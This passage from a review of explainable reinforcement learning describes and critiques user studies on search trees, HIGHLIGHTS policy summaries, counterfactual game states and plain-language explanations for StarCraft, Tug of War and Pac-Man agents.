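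Khanna and colleagues state that people using the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. That figure is an average odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood. Judging by the recall scores, people using the procedure were about three times as likely to find a given fault.

The evidence for better precision is weaker, with a p-value just below 0.05. Anyone checking the reports would also have more unproductive ones to deal with, because the procedure group submitted about 11 more reports per person than faults found, compared with between five and six in the other group.

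However, precision may understate how often people were right, because repeated reports of the same fault and valid complaints about something outside the list of ten both lowered the score. People in the procedure group labeled about 70 of their 435 reports with phrases such as "no problem", which suggests that some of these reports recorded a check rather than a fault. The requirement to finish each row may have encouraged such entries and inflated the number of reports.

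### Why the procedure helped

Both groups had the same trees, so the gain in recall must have come from how people used them. Alan Fern, one of the researchers, said that good tools are "only part of the story" (Frandzel, 2022, *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*).

It is harder to tell which part of the procedure helped, because the procedure group searched in a fixed order, answered more questions, could label problems and spent significantly more time on both decisions. A group that received no questions but had to spend the same amount of time on every row would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra time alone. The researchers found no significant difference in reported workload, although 14 of the 65 participants did not complete the workload questionnaire.

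Labels that referred to the game, calculations or the AI's predictions correlated with higher scores (0.45 to 0.54). Thinking of a general label may help people recognize a second fault of the same kind. But people who understood a fault would also find it easier to label, so these correlations don't show that labelling helped.

The two experiments also don't show how the tree and the procedure work together, because Dodge and colleagues gave every participant the procedure and Khanna and colleagues gave every participant the tree. The procedure might help just as much with reward bars, or it might help mainly when there is a large tree to search. An experiment with four groups could test this by giving participants either a full tree or a simple list, with or without the procedure.

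### Large trees and subtle faults

Khanna and colleagues made the faults easier to find than they would be in practice. They displayed only five of the agent's 20 candidate purchases (the two best, the two worst and one from the middle) and ensured that these five included every fault. Outside a study, a reviewer would have thousands of predicted states and no guarantee that the displayed ones included a mistake.

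The faults were also more obvious than the agent's own. The researchers started from mistakes that had occurred naturally, but altered nine of the ten because people in early trials rarely noticed the originals. They changed one display to show 21 marines in a lane where the agent had only four marine buildings, and in another they turned a predicted win into a predicted loss. The altered trees no longer showed exactly what the agent had calculated, so they lost some of the faithfulness that makes a search tree attractive.

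The researchers left one fault unaltered: a single marine was missing from a predicted state. None of the 32 people without the procedure found it. The recall scores therefore probably overstate how well people would find natural faults, though the comparison between the groups is fair.

Once someone has noticed a type of fault, a script can check every state in a tree for it, however small the fault. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues (2021), in *Why did my AI Agent Lose?*, built the review procedure into a visual analytics tool to help people assess agents in more complex environments. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) adapts the review to teams of people and agents. The team reviews each short mission before trying again, so people can use what they learn about the agent.

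## Summaries of an agent's whole strategy

A policy summary shows a short selection of moments from an agent's play. Someone deciding whether to rely on the agent can't inspect a search tree for each of the hundreds or thousands of decisions in a match, and most of a full replay is routine. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) compares a policy summary to the videos that sports scouts compile from a player's games, except that the summary should also include the agent's failures.

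### How the program selects moments

HIGHLIGHTS, the program that Amir and Amir wrote, looks for states in which a wrong action would cost the agent a lot. It defines the importance of a state as the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values of the available actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The table applies this rule to four invented states from an RTS match. Its last column gives a variant that a later experiment used.

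| State | Best Q-value | Second-best | Worst | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy army attacks the main base | 60 | 58 | −40 | 100 | 2 |
| Enemy army attacks the main base again | 55 | 35 | −35 | 90 | 20 |
| Enemy leaves a base undefended | 80 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Workers mine, no enemy in sight | 42 | 41 | 38 | 4 | 1 |

The program runs the agent through many games and keeps a fixed number of states. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the least important saved state if the new one has a larger gap. A viewer would learn little from a single state, so the program also saves the states just before and after it. In Amir and Amir's experiments, each summary had five clips of 40 states, drawn from 50 games.

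With room for only two clips, this rule would choose both attacks on the main base, which look much the same. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids this by comparing each new state with the most similar state already in the summary. Suppose the summary contains the first attack, which scores 100, and the undefended base, which scores 50, when the second attack begins with a score of 90. The basic version replaces the undefended base with the second attack because the second attack scores higher. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the second attack with the first and leaves it out because it scores lower, so the viewer sees the agent both defend and attack. The designer has to supply a measure of how similar two states are.

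### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and these averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Forty people recruited through Mechanical Turk watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which agent should play for them, with a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. Every participant saw three types of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, randomly chosen clips, and clips from the start of play.

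The odds of a right choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. (The reported p-value for the comparison with random clips is 0.001, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.008.) When each pair of agents was analyzed separately, the advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair trained for 400 and 2,000 games. The opening clips misled people most when they compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent looked reckless because it took more risks early.

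In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again did better than random clips. The diversity version did better than the basic one only when participants compared the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart (p = 0.007). Participants often justified their choice between these two by pointing to a clip in which a ghost ate the weaker agent. Their choice was correct, but one death is weak evidence of how often an agent dies. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries also tell viewers how likely each situation is.

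People's confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't realize how much it leaves out.

### Selected moments with and without saliency maps

A summary shows what the agent does but not what it responds to, so Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, added saliency maps, drawn in green over the clips. They tested the maps and how the moments were chosen separately, again in Pac-Man. Pac-Man is not an RTS game, since the player moves one character through a fully visible maze and has no economy or army to manage.

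The agents in this version had nine actions instead of four, and two of the three agents almost ignored some actions, so the lowest Q-value could be arbitrary. Huber and colleagues therefore had to change the importance rule, and used the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions instead. The new rule also has a weakness. In the last column of the table above, the first attack on the main base falls from first place to third because the agent has two good replies to it, although a bad reply would still be a disaster.

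The researchers trained three agents with different rewards. One played for the normal score, one earned points only for eating power pills (which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts), and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. They assigned 133 people from Mechanical Turk to four groups of 33 or 34. Participants first watched a summary of each agent, described its strategy and chose up to three objects that were most important to that strategy. They then compared the agents in pairs and decided which one should play for them.

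| Group | Score for picking objects | Right choices between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments and saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected moments and saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Selected moments helped people identify the important objects, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). They also helped people choose between agents, but this effect was significant only without maps (p = 0.014, compared with 0.180 with maps). People who saw only random moments chose barely better than chance.

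The maps produced no significant improvement on either task. Among people who saw random moments, those with maps scored lower on objects. The researchers tested only for a benefit and report p = 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035. This is weak evidence of harm because nobody had predicted it, but an extra display may not be harmless.

People wrote somewhat better descriptions when they saw maps as well as selected moments (2.13 points compared with 1.50, p = 0.088). People with maps more often noticed that the agents attended mainly to Pac-Man's immediate surroundings, while people with selected moments more often identified an agent's goal. The two kinds of explanation may therefore complement each other, but most participants made little use of the maps, and fewer than one in three of their justifications mentioned the green highlighting.

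Huber and colleagues suggest that the maps were hard to follow in a moving video and that novices struggled to interpret them. Some people in early trials thought an agent was good because its highlights were spread across the screen, when it had not yet learned what to attend to. The researchers also found that the maps hardly changed when the network evaluated a different action, so the maps could not show why the agent chose one move over another. The reward bars that Septon and colleagues later added to summaries do show why.

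### The actions of a StarCraft team as a timetable

*Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) condenses whole matches into lists of actions. The matches come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a collection of small RTS battles in which each unit has its own agent. In one of the two scenarios, four siege tanks fight four enemy units. In the other, the tanks also have to pass through eight points on the map to reach a target.

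The summaries come from a memory network called EM-ART, which works as follows:

1. It receives the tanks' actions as events, each with a time stamp, and compares every new event with those it has stored. If the match is close enough, it merges the two into a more general event. Otherwise, it stores the new one separately. A setting called vigilance determines how close the match must be.
2. A second layer does the same with episodes, which are sequences of events.
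3. The program reads an episode back in blocks of time, keeps the significant events and removes repetitions.

In the published example, the program reduced a winning match of 254 steps to 60 blocks of time, which the paper prints as a 26-line table. The tanks move west and north in steps 1 to 4, then south in steps 5 to 8. Between steps 57 and 76, they attack the four enemies one after another.

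The table contains only directions and targets, although Wai and colleagues call the result a high-level strategy. An experienced player might recognize from the attacks that the tanks are using a real tactic, concentrating their fire, but a novice would have to be told. From step 77, every line also includes the code for "no operation". In the standard version of these battles, only destroyed units take that action, so the team had probably lost at least one tank, but readers have to infer this.

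In an online survey, participants watched matches with and without these explanations and answered six questions about each of five matches on a scale from 1 to 5. Wai and colleagues report 86.67% agreement that the explanations were clear, useful and satisfying in the simpler scenario, and 83.33% in the harder one. These percentages equal 26 and 25 out of 30, and six questions about each of five matches make 30 questions. The percentages may therefore be the share of questions with a high average rating rather than the share of people who agreed. If so, the scenarios differed by one question.

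The paper does not give the number of participants. Their ratings show that they liked the explanations, but the survey did not test whether they understood the agents.

### Selecting moments without Q-values

The HIGHLIGHTS rule needs Q-values, and agents like AlphaStar choose by action probabilities instead. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, offer replacements that work with such agents. They calculate several measures of what might interest a viewer at each step, and they applied them to a StarCraft II combat task, among other environments. Their substitute for the gap between Q-values, which they call riskiness, is

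riskiness = 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely actions. If an agent would attack with probability 0.90 and retreat with probability 0.05, the riskiness is 0.70. With probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, it is −0.90.

This is a rough substitute, because probabilities show how strongly the agent prefers an action, not how much depends on it. An agent may almost always send idle workers to mine, even though a short delay would do little harm, and it may be undecided between two ways to save its base. Sequeira and Gervasio expect riskiness to give values similar to their measure of the agent's confidence.

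Their measure of incongruity seems more promising for RTS games. It uses the agent's estimate of how good a state is, V(s), which actor-critic agents learn during training:

incongruity = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the estimate falls from 60 to 20 when an unseen army appears, the agent receives no reward, and γ is 0.9. The incongruity, before the program rescales it, is 0.9 × 20 − 60 = −42, which means the moment went much worse than the agent expected. The developers who examined the Tug of War agent searched for similar moments by hand. Such a moment shows when the agent detected the problem, but the mistake may have been a failure to scout two minutes earlier.

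The 2023 study analysed the agents computationally and did not test the measures on viewers. In an earlier user study, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) used similar measures to choose short clips of agents with different abilities, then showed people the clips. According to their later paper, some measures conveyed an agent's competence better than others, and a variety of measures helped people understand it. Huber and colleagues add that the clips helped people identify situations where an agent needed more training.

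### Summaries of who does what

Clips don't explain a team well, because viewers have to work out for themselves which agents depend on which others. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) instead summarizes the order of tasks and how the agents divide them. In these teams, each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings.

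Boggess and colleagues' program draws a Hasse diagram, in which each point is a task, labelled with the agents that completed it, and an arrow means that one task came before another. Suppose that in an RTS game, one agent builds a barracks and then joins an attack, while another scouts and then joins the same attack. The diagram has arrows from the barracks to the attack and from scouting to the attack, but none between the barracks and scouting, because no agent did both. The program adds points and arrows from each agent's task list in turn, then deletes every arrow that other arrows already imply. Boggess and colleagues prove that the result preserves every agent's own order of tasks.

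They tested the program in four grid worlds: search and rescue, food collection, a warehouse with several robots, and a maze where agents open doors for each other. None is an RTS game, though commanding an army also involves dividing up tasks and having units wait for one another.

Twenty people each answered six questions using this summary and six using a baseline that showed a separate flowchart for every agent. They had to judge, for example, whether certain robots could complete a task or whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they got 4.25 of six right with the summary and 3.1 with the baseline, a significant difference (p ≤ 0.01).

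The format probably contributed to this. Participants saw the diagrams as a table of agents and tasks and a list of rules about the order of tasks, which answer such questions almost directly. With the baseline, they had to piece together the same information from several flowcharts. The format helps people who need to know how a team coordinates, but the study doesn't show whether they could use it to judge how well the team plays.

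People hardly preferred the new summary, even though they learned their scores before rating it. Only one of seven ratings, completeness, was significantly higher (p ≤ 0.04), and with that many ratings tested, this could easily be due to chance. Boggess and colleagues suggest that the preference was weak because people were used to flowcharts. In a second study, 21 people received written answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. These answers, which also stated what *may* have to happen first, improved test scores and all seven ratings compared with a baseline.

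Each diagram describes a single match, which is a larger difficulty for RTS games. The summary in the user study showed the three most frequent plans from 100 matches. In the largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 matches produced 100 different diagrams, so no plan was more frequent than any other. StarCraft matches would vary far more than these.

### Why short clips suit RTS games badly

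The HIGHLIGHTS rule also has a problem when many actions are available. Amir and Amir warn that the gap between the best and worst actions may then mean little, because the agent would never consider the worst one. An RTS agent can nearly always give an absurd order, such as telling its whole army to walk away from a fight. Comparing the best action with the second-best doesn't solve this, since the second-best of millions of possible orders may differ from the best only in one soldier's destination.

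The rule also favours fights over strategy. A Q-value is the return expected if the agent takes one action and then goes back to its normal policy. Suppose a second mining base is worth 100 points. If the agent trains a soldier instead, it can still order the base a second later and might lose only one point. The gap is therefore tiny at every moment, even though the agent would lose all 100 points by never building the base. In a fight, one wrong order can lose an army immediately. A summary based on these gaps would probably consist mostly of combat, which distracted the students in the StarCraft replay study from decisions about bases and scouting.

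Short clips make this worse. In the study by Huber and colleagues, a clip covered 21 states, or about three seconds of play, which is enough to show Pac-Man turning away from a ghost. In StarCraft II, a clip that short might show a worker starting a building but not the reason for it, which appears minutes later. Longer clips would help, but five three-minute clips would last as long as many full matches.

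The designer also has to decide where to point the camera. Pac-Man's maze fits on one screen, but an RTS agent may defend one base, attack another and order workers to build a third at once. A clip that follows the fight leaves out the rest of the decision. A timetable like that of Wai and colleagues needs no camera and covers the whole match, but it doesn't show the situation each action responds to.

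### The case for summaries when judging an agent

Despite these problems, a person judging an agent needs some account of its overall behaviour. *Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) argues that intelligent systems lack a way to present their strategy and their expected behaviour under different conditions. To choose between two agents, or decide when to take over from one, a person needs to know what they will do in situations that have not yet come up, and even a perfect explanation of one attack doesn't show whether the agent can defend.

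Explanations of single decisions also face the problem of selection, because somebody has to choose which decisions to explain. Huber and colleagues point out that studies of local explanations usually don't test this choice. In the tank experiment, for instance, the researchers chose the 14 decision points themselves. The Pac-Man results suggest that such choices matter a great deal, since changing which moments were shown affected people's understanding more than adding maps did.

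The main objection to HIGHLIGHTS is that it chooses what to show using the Q-values of the agent that people are trying to assess. If an agent has not learned that an undefended base is dangerous, all its actions there will have similar Q-values, and the summary will leave the situation out. Early in a match, the Tug of War agent gave nearly all its options the same chance of winning, so HIGHLIGHTS would skip its openings, whether they were good or bad. A viewer could get a favourable impression of an agent because the summary omitted its worst blind spots.

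Amir and Amir propose combining the importance ratings of several agents, which would help if the agents have different blind spots. To help people choose between two agents, they suggest showing situations in which the two would act differently. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne envision people and agents producing summaries together. In an RTS game, an experienced player could ask to see how the agent responds to an early attack or a hidden base, regardless of the Q-values it assigns to them.

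## Counterfactual game states: what would have changed the agent's choice

If an agent takes action *a* in state *s*, a counterfactual state *s′* differs from *s* as little as possible but leads the agent to take another action, *a′*. For example, a viewer who sees an agent retreat could remove one enemy tank from the map and check whether the agent still retreats. If it attacks instead, the tank mattered to its decision. A summary can show that an agent often retreats, but not what would have made it stay and fight.

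Researchers also use "counterfactual" for what would have followed if the agent had acted differently. *CODEX* (Mathes, Inman and colleagues, 2023) uses it this way for agents that play two StarCraft II minigames. These agents learn to predict how the game continues, so the system can show what an agent predicts would follow an action it did not take. The Tug of War search trees also show this kind of counterfactual, but they don't show how the game would have to differ for the agent to choose another purchase.

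Counterfactual states are easy to find when a few numbers describe the game. Madumal and colleagues could reach a different action in their decision tree just by lowering the number of barracks, and the why-not answers from their causal graphs also compared an actual number with an alternative. Counterfactual states are harder to find for images, because changes that nobody would notice can flip a network's choice. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits a group at Oregon State University with the first method for generating counterfactual states.

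### How a network draws an altered state

That group, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, worked with Atari games. They started with a trained agent and left its network unchanged. This network condenses the game image into a list of 256 numbers, *z*, and then turns *z* into a probability for each action. The researchers trained four more components around it:

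- The encoder condenses the image into 16 numbers.
- The discriminator predicts the agent's action probabilities from these 16 numbers. Training pushes the encoder to make this prediction fail, so the 16 numbers should keep only what has no bearing on the agent's choice.
- The generator redraws the image from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. Anything in the image that relates to the choice has to come from the probabilities.
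- The Wasserstein autoencoder translates *z* into a more compact list, *w*, and back. Small moves in this space are more likely to produce realistic results.

To create a counterfactual state, the program holds the 16 numbers fixed and moves *w* away from its starting point, *w*₀. It looks for the point that minimizes

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′))

where p(a′) is the probability of the desired action. The first term keeps the new point close to the old one, and the second falls as the desired action becomes more likely. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the second term by about 2.2, so the move pays off only if it adds less than that to the squared distance. The program then calculates the action probabilities at the new point, and the generator draws an image from these and the unchanged 16 numbers.

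Setting the probability of the desired action to 1 would be simpler, but the generator could then draw an unrealistic image, because the agent may never produce such probabilities. A viewer would learn little from an impossible image about how the agent plays the real game. Even without this shortcut, the method sometimes produces unrealistic images. In Seaquest, where the player steers one submarine, one altered state contained two. Small objects, such as shots, sometimes disappeared.

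Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate images from Space Invaders on a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real images averaged 4.97, altered ones 4.00, and images from a simplified version of the network 1.93. The difference between real and altered images was not significant (p = 0.458), but their averages differed by almost a full point, so this result is not good evidence that they looked equally real.

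### Finding an agent that could not see its own ship

In a second study, Olson and colleagues tested whether altered states help people find a fault. They trained two Space Invaders agents with similar scores and hid the player's ship from one of them. Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one was malfunctioning. They also guessed whether that agent was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

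Participants then examined ten decisions by each agent. For each decision, they saw the original image, a changed image in which the agent was supposed to act differently, and a version with the differences highlighted. They marked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their answers and judged the agents again.

Half the participants saw generated images. The other half saw real images, which the program chose by searching 25 million recorded steps for the most similar moment when the agent had acted differently.

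| Changed images | Found the flawed agent before | Found the flawed agent after | Identified the exact flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real image | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had identified the exact flaw before seeing the explanations. Both groups did the same exercises, so extra time and practice cannot explain why only one group improved. The paper reports several p-values for the improvement with generated images, and the tests do not seem to account for the same people answering twice. The result still holds under a paired test, which gives a p-value of about 0.02 even in the least favourable case that fits the published counts.

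The real images were plausible but often differed from the original in many ways. Some had extra aliens, and in one the flawed agent's ship was in a different position, which hid the fault. Olson and colleagues conclude that people learned more from an imperfect image similar to the original than from a real one that differed more.

However, this fault suited the method unusually well. The flawed agent's ship never moved in the generated images, so participants could find the fault by noticing which object stayed in place, without understanding any of the agent's decisions. The researchers also used a stronger setting for the flawed agent to make the changes more visible. The study is good evidence that altered images can reveal an object the agent ignores, but weaker evidence that they explain how it uses other objects.

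### Three Pac-Man agents with different strategies

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) developed a simpler method and gave people a harder task. They sorted recorded game images by the action the agent chose, then trained a network to translate images from one group to another, much as other networks turn pictures of horses into zebras. During training, the new image had to look like the real game, a second network had to classify it under the desired action, and translating it back had to restore the original. The last requirement discourages unnecessary changes.

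This method needs only recorded states and actions, not access to the agent's network. To test it, Huber and colleagues fed the altered images back to the agents and counted how often the agents chose the intended action.

| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Olson and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, normal score | 59% | 28% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for avoiding ghosts | 46% | 20% |
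| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, blind to its ship | 53% | 17% |

The newer method did much better, but 30% to 54% of its images still did not have the labeled effect. The test may have been somewhat harsh, because the agents normally receive four successive frames, which show movement, but the researchers gave them four copies of one altered frame. The last two rows concern the same two agents as the earlier user study, so people apparently found the blind agent with the help of images that mostly failed to change its action.

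In the user study, participants saw images of five important moments from each Pac-Man agent's play and chose the objects that mattered most to its strategy. They could score one point per agent. One group saw only the original images, while the other two groups could use a slider to blend each image into an altered version.

| Group | Participants | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 30 | 0.80 |
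| Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

People given GANterfactual-RL did significantly better than those given no altered images (p = 0.001) and those given the older method (p = 0.038). The first difference is large, but the way participants were excluded may have increased it. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group and removed, among others, anyone who never looked at the altered images, a rule that could not apply to the group that had none.

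Understanding the agents' strategies did not help participants choose which agent should play for them, whether the aim was to score more points or to survive longer. They may have known an agent's goal without knowing how well pursuing it would work in Pac-Man. Huber and colleagues note that people often expect the agent that survives longest to score the most, although an aggressive agent can earn more by eating ghosts.

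People who saw altered images from the older method were also significantly less satisfied than people who saw only the originals (p = 0.004). For GANterfactual-RL, the researchers tested only for an increase in satisfaction, but the p-value of 0.996 suggests a decrease. Some participants complained about visual errors in the altered images.

### Comparing two purchases in Tug of War

These experiments used Atari games, in which the agents had five or six actions and controlled one character or ship. For RTS play, *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) instead left the game state unchanged and explained why the agent preferred one action to another by comparing the outcomes the agent predicted for each.

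Their agent for Tug of War first predicts 17 features of the future. Twelve are the damage that each of the three unit types will do to each of the four bases. The others indicate which base will end up weakest and whether the game will last all 40 rounds. A second network, *C*, combines these predictions into a Q-value:

Q(s, a) = C(F(s, a))

Here *F(s, a)* is the list of predictions about what will happen if the agent takes action *a* and then follows its own policy. The Q-value depends on the action only through these predictions, so they are part of the decision, as reward bars are. Unlike reward bars, this method also works when the only reward is for winning.

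To explain a preference, the program divides the difference between two Q-values among the features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *C* equals the damage to the enemy base minus the square of the damage to the agent's own base. Defending leads to 0.3 enemy damage and 0.2 own damage, for a value of 0.3 − 0.04 = 0.26. Attacking leads to 0.5 and 0.8, for a value of 0.5 − 0.64 = −0.14. The difference of 0.40 breaks down as follows:

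| Feature | Defend minus attack | Average effect on the Q-value per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the enemy base | −0.2 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Damage to the agent's own base | −0.6 | −1 | +0.6 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.4** |

The average effect is the slope of *C* averaged along a straight line between the two sets of predictions. When there are many features, the program highlights only as many reasons as are needed to account for the preference, as Khan and colleagues' system did. Here, the protection of the agent's own base is enough.

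In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the agent had too few marines to stop enemy immortals in the top lane. It sensibly preferred buying units for that lane over a larger purchase for the bottom lane, mainly because it predicted that the immortals would otherwise do 80% damage to its top base. In another game, the enemy was attacking the bottom lane in force, but the agent bought only one building there despite having 1,500 minerals. It lost the base and the game. The explanation showed that the agent's optimistic prediction of the damage its banelings would do in the top lane had outweighed the need to defend. Further analysis suggested that the agent had never lost to such an attack in training.

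Lin and colleagues did not test these explanations on users, and they name user studies as future work. Their examples show that experts can use the method to diagnose a mistake, but not how often a player or novice would make the same diagnosis. The explanations also don't show how much smaller the enemy's attack would have to be for the agent to choose differently.

### Altered states in StarCraft II

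In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) generated altered states for a StarCraft II minigame in which the agent captures objectives, receives reinforcements and destroys an enemy command post. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) therefore generalize too broadly in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* when they write that researchers have applied counterfactuals in reinforcement learning "only in simplified environments like Gridworld and Atari games".

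It is only a partial counterexample, because its altered states are meant to change how good the agent rates its position, how confident it is, or how much harm it expects from a mistake, rather than which action it takes. In one example, adding an objective that the agent could capture raised its estimate of its position. This shows a viewer that the agent values such objectives, but not whether it would have acted differently.

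Yeh and colleagues trained a network to condense each game state into a short code and to predict the agent's estimates from that code. Their method changes the code until the predicted estimate has moved far enough, then turns the code back into a game state. It also adjusts the code to make the state more plausible. They compared this method with picking the nearest real state from the recordings.

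| Method | Successful attempts | Difference from the original | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest real state | 100% | 1,746 | 7.5 |
| Generated state | 97% | 83 | 33.7 |

The nearest real states differed from the originals about 20 times as much as the generated states did, so a viewer could hardly tell which difference mattered. But the generated states were less plausible, and 46 from 600 attempts exceeded the researchers' anomaly threshold. The 97% cannot be compared with the success rates in the Atari games, because Yeh and colleagues checked the effect with a trained predictor instead of running the agent on the new state. They did not test the explanations on people.

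Part of the difficulty is that StarCraft II represents a state as several map layers, some numeric and some categorical, which have to be consistent with each other. The network's mistakes included partly drawn units and duplicates of structures that should exist only once.

An altered state can also look right but break the rules of the game. For example, the player must have had the buildings and resources to produce the army shown. Gajcin and colleagues found this problem in a much simpler simulation, in which an agent moves bicycles among five stations. They adapted GANterfactual-RL to this task, and only 82% of its altered states satisfied basic constraints, such as no station holding more bicycles than it has room for.

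Even when an edited game state is legal, the edit may not be a small change. If a program removes ten enemy soldiers, the enemy would have either lost them in a fight or spent the money on something else, and either would change other things on the map. The agent may also remember soldiers it saw earlier, even after they are removed. GANterfactual-RL can sort Atari images by five or six actions, but a full StarCraft II agent has so many possible orders that someone would first have to group them into choices such as attacking or expanding.

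Gajcin and colleagues also tested methods that search for counterfactuals among states the simulation can reach. One goes back several steps and looks for other actions that would have changed the current decision. This would suit RTS games, where the reasons for a decision often lie minutes in the past. All the states these methods found were plausible, but finding each one took 35 to 191 seconds on average. GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond, after many hours of training. In StarCraft II, these searches would have to cover far more actions and much longer histories.

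## Explanations in plain sentences and explanations given during play

A viewer who compares two versions of a game state still has to put the agent's reason into words. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, built LangXRL, a system that writes the explanation for the viewer. They first interviewed ten people who use explanation tools in their work with reinforcement learning. Three complained that some explanations made an agent seem more intelligent than it was. For instance, one tool's explanation was that a self-driving car sped up because the next traffic light was about to turn green, but the interviewee suspected that the car sped up because the road ran downhill.

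### How LangXRL builds a sentence

LangXRL checks what the agent would have done if it had not seen a particular object:

1. The program hides one object, such as an enemy soldier, in the agent's observation.
2. It gives the altered observation to the agent's own network and measures how far the action probabilities shift.
3. It repeats this for other objects and moments, and draws an arrow wherever one object has enough influence on another at the next step. The result is an influence graph.
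4. It searches the graph for the object that influenced the decision most and the object that the decision influenced most.
5. It fills in a template with the cause, the action and the result. In the published example, a car observed a pedestrian moving right, so it braked to avoid the pedestrian.

The measure in step 2 is

influence = D_JS[π(· | τ) ‖ π(· | τ⁻ⁱ)]

Here τ is everything the agent has observed so far, and τ⁻ⁱ is the same record with object *i* hidden. D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose a soldier would attack with probability 0.8 and retreat with probability 0.2. If hiding an enemy swaps the two probabilities, that enemy's influence is 0.28. If hiding it only lowers the probability of attack to 0.7, the influence is 0.01.

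The first half of each sentence is tied to the policy because it comes from running the agent's network. The second half is less reliable because the program finds an effect of the action and the template presents it as the action's purpose. If a soldier retreats and the enemy then shoots at someone else, the program could give redirecting the enemy's fire as the reason for the retreat. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez developed their test of strategic links because records of what followed an action can't show whether such claims are true.

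The graph's arrows should also cover enemies and pedestrians, but the formula needs action probabilities, and units run by the game's built-in AI have no learned policy to supply them. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they handle this. They acknowledge that a sentence includes only the most influential factor, even when a second one matters just as much.

### A baseline that learned from players

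The study compared LangXRL with a method that Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues developed for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river (*Rationalization*, 2017). Twelve people played Frogger while thinking aloud, producing 225 pairs of actions and reasons. The researchers turned these into rules for generating many more sentences, then trained a network to translate game states and actions into sentences, much as other networks translate between languages.

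On three maps, 69% to 80% of the sentences matched the right rule, compared with 17% to 20% for a baseline that always used the most common rule. A sentence could match by suiting the situation, without giving the agent's actual reason for moving. Ehsan and colleagues define a rationalization as the explanation a person would give for the same behaviour, and accept that it need not reflect the agent's true decision process.

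In a follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained one version of the sentence generator on the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which was enough for an agent to learn to play well. A second version received the whole board and wrote more detailed sentences. Where the situation allowed, participants preferred the detailed sentences for understanding how the agent behaves. But those sentences could mention logs and trucks that an agent limited to the smaller window had never seen.

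### Driving and combat with 14 participants

Wu and colleagues recruited seven developers of reinforcement learning agents and seven users of their agents. Everyone used both methods on two tasks, a driving simulation and a small StarCraft II battle between two teams of units. The battle had no bases or economy, so it tested only the combat part of an RTS game.

The researchers created faults by overriding the agents' decisions at ten moments in each task, and asked the developers to find the faults. Later, each participant controlled one car or soldier while trained agents controlled the others.

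| Outcome | LangXRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: planted faults found | 87.1% | 66.2% |
| Driving: trips completed | 90.3% | 68.4% |
| StarCraft II: battles won | 65.2% | 51.5% |

Wu and colleagues say the fault-finding results for StarCraft II were similar to those for driving. When using LangXRL, the developers also reported 33 driving decisions that nobody had tampered with, and other practitioners agreed that 27 of these were abnormal.

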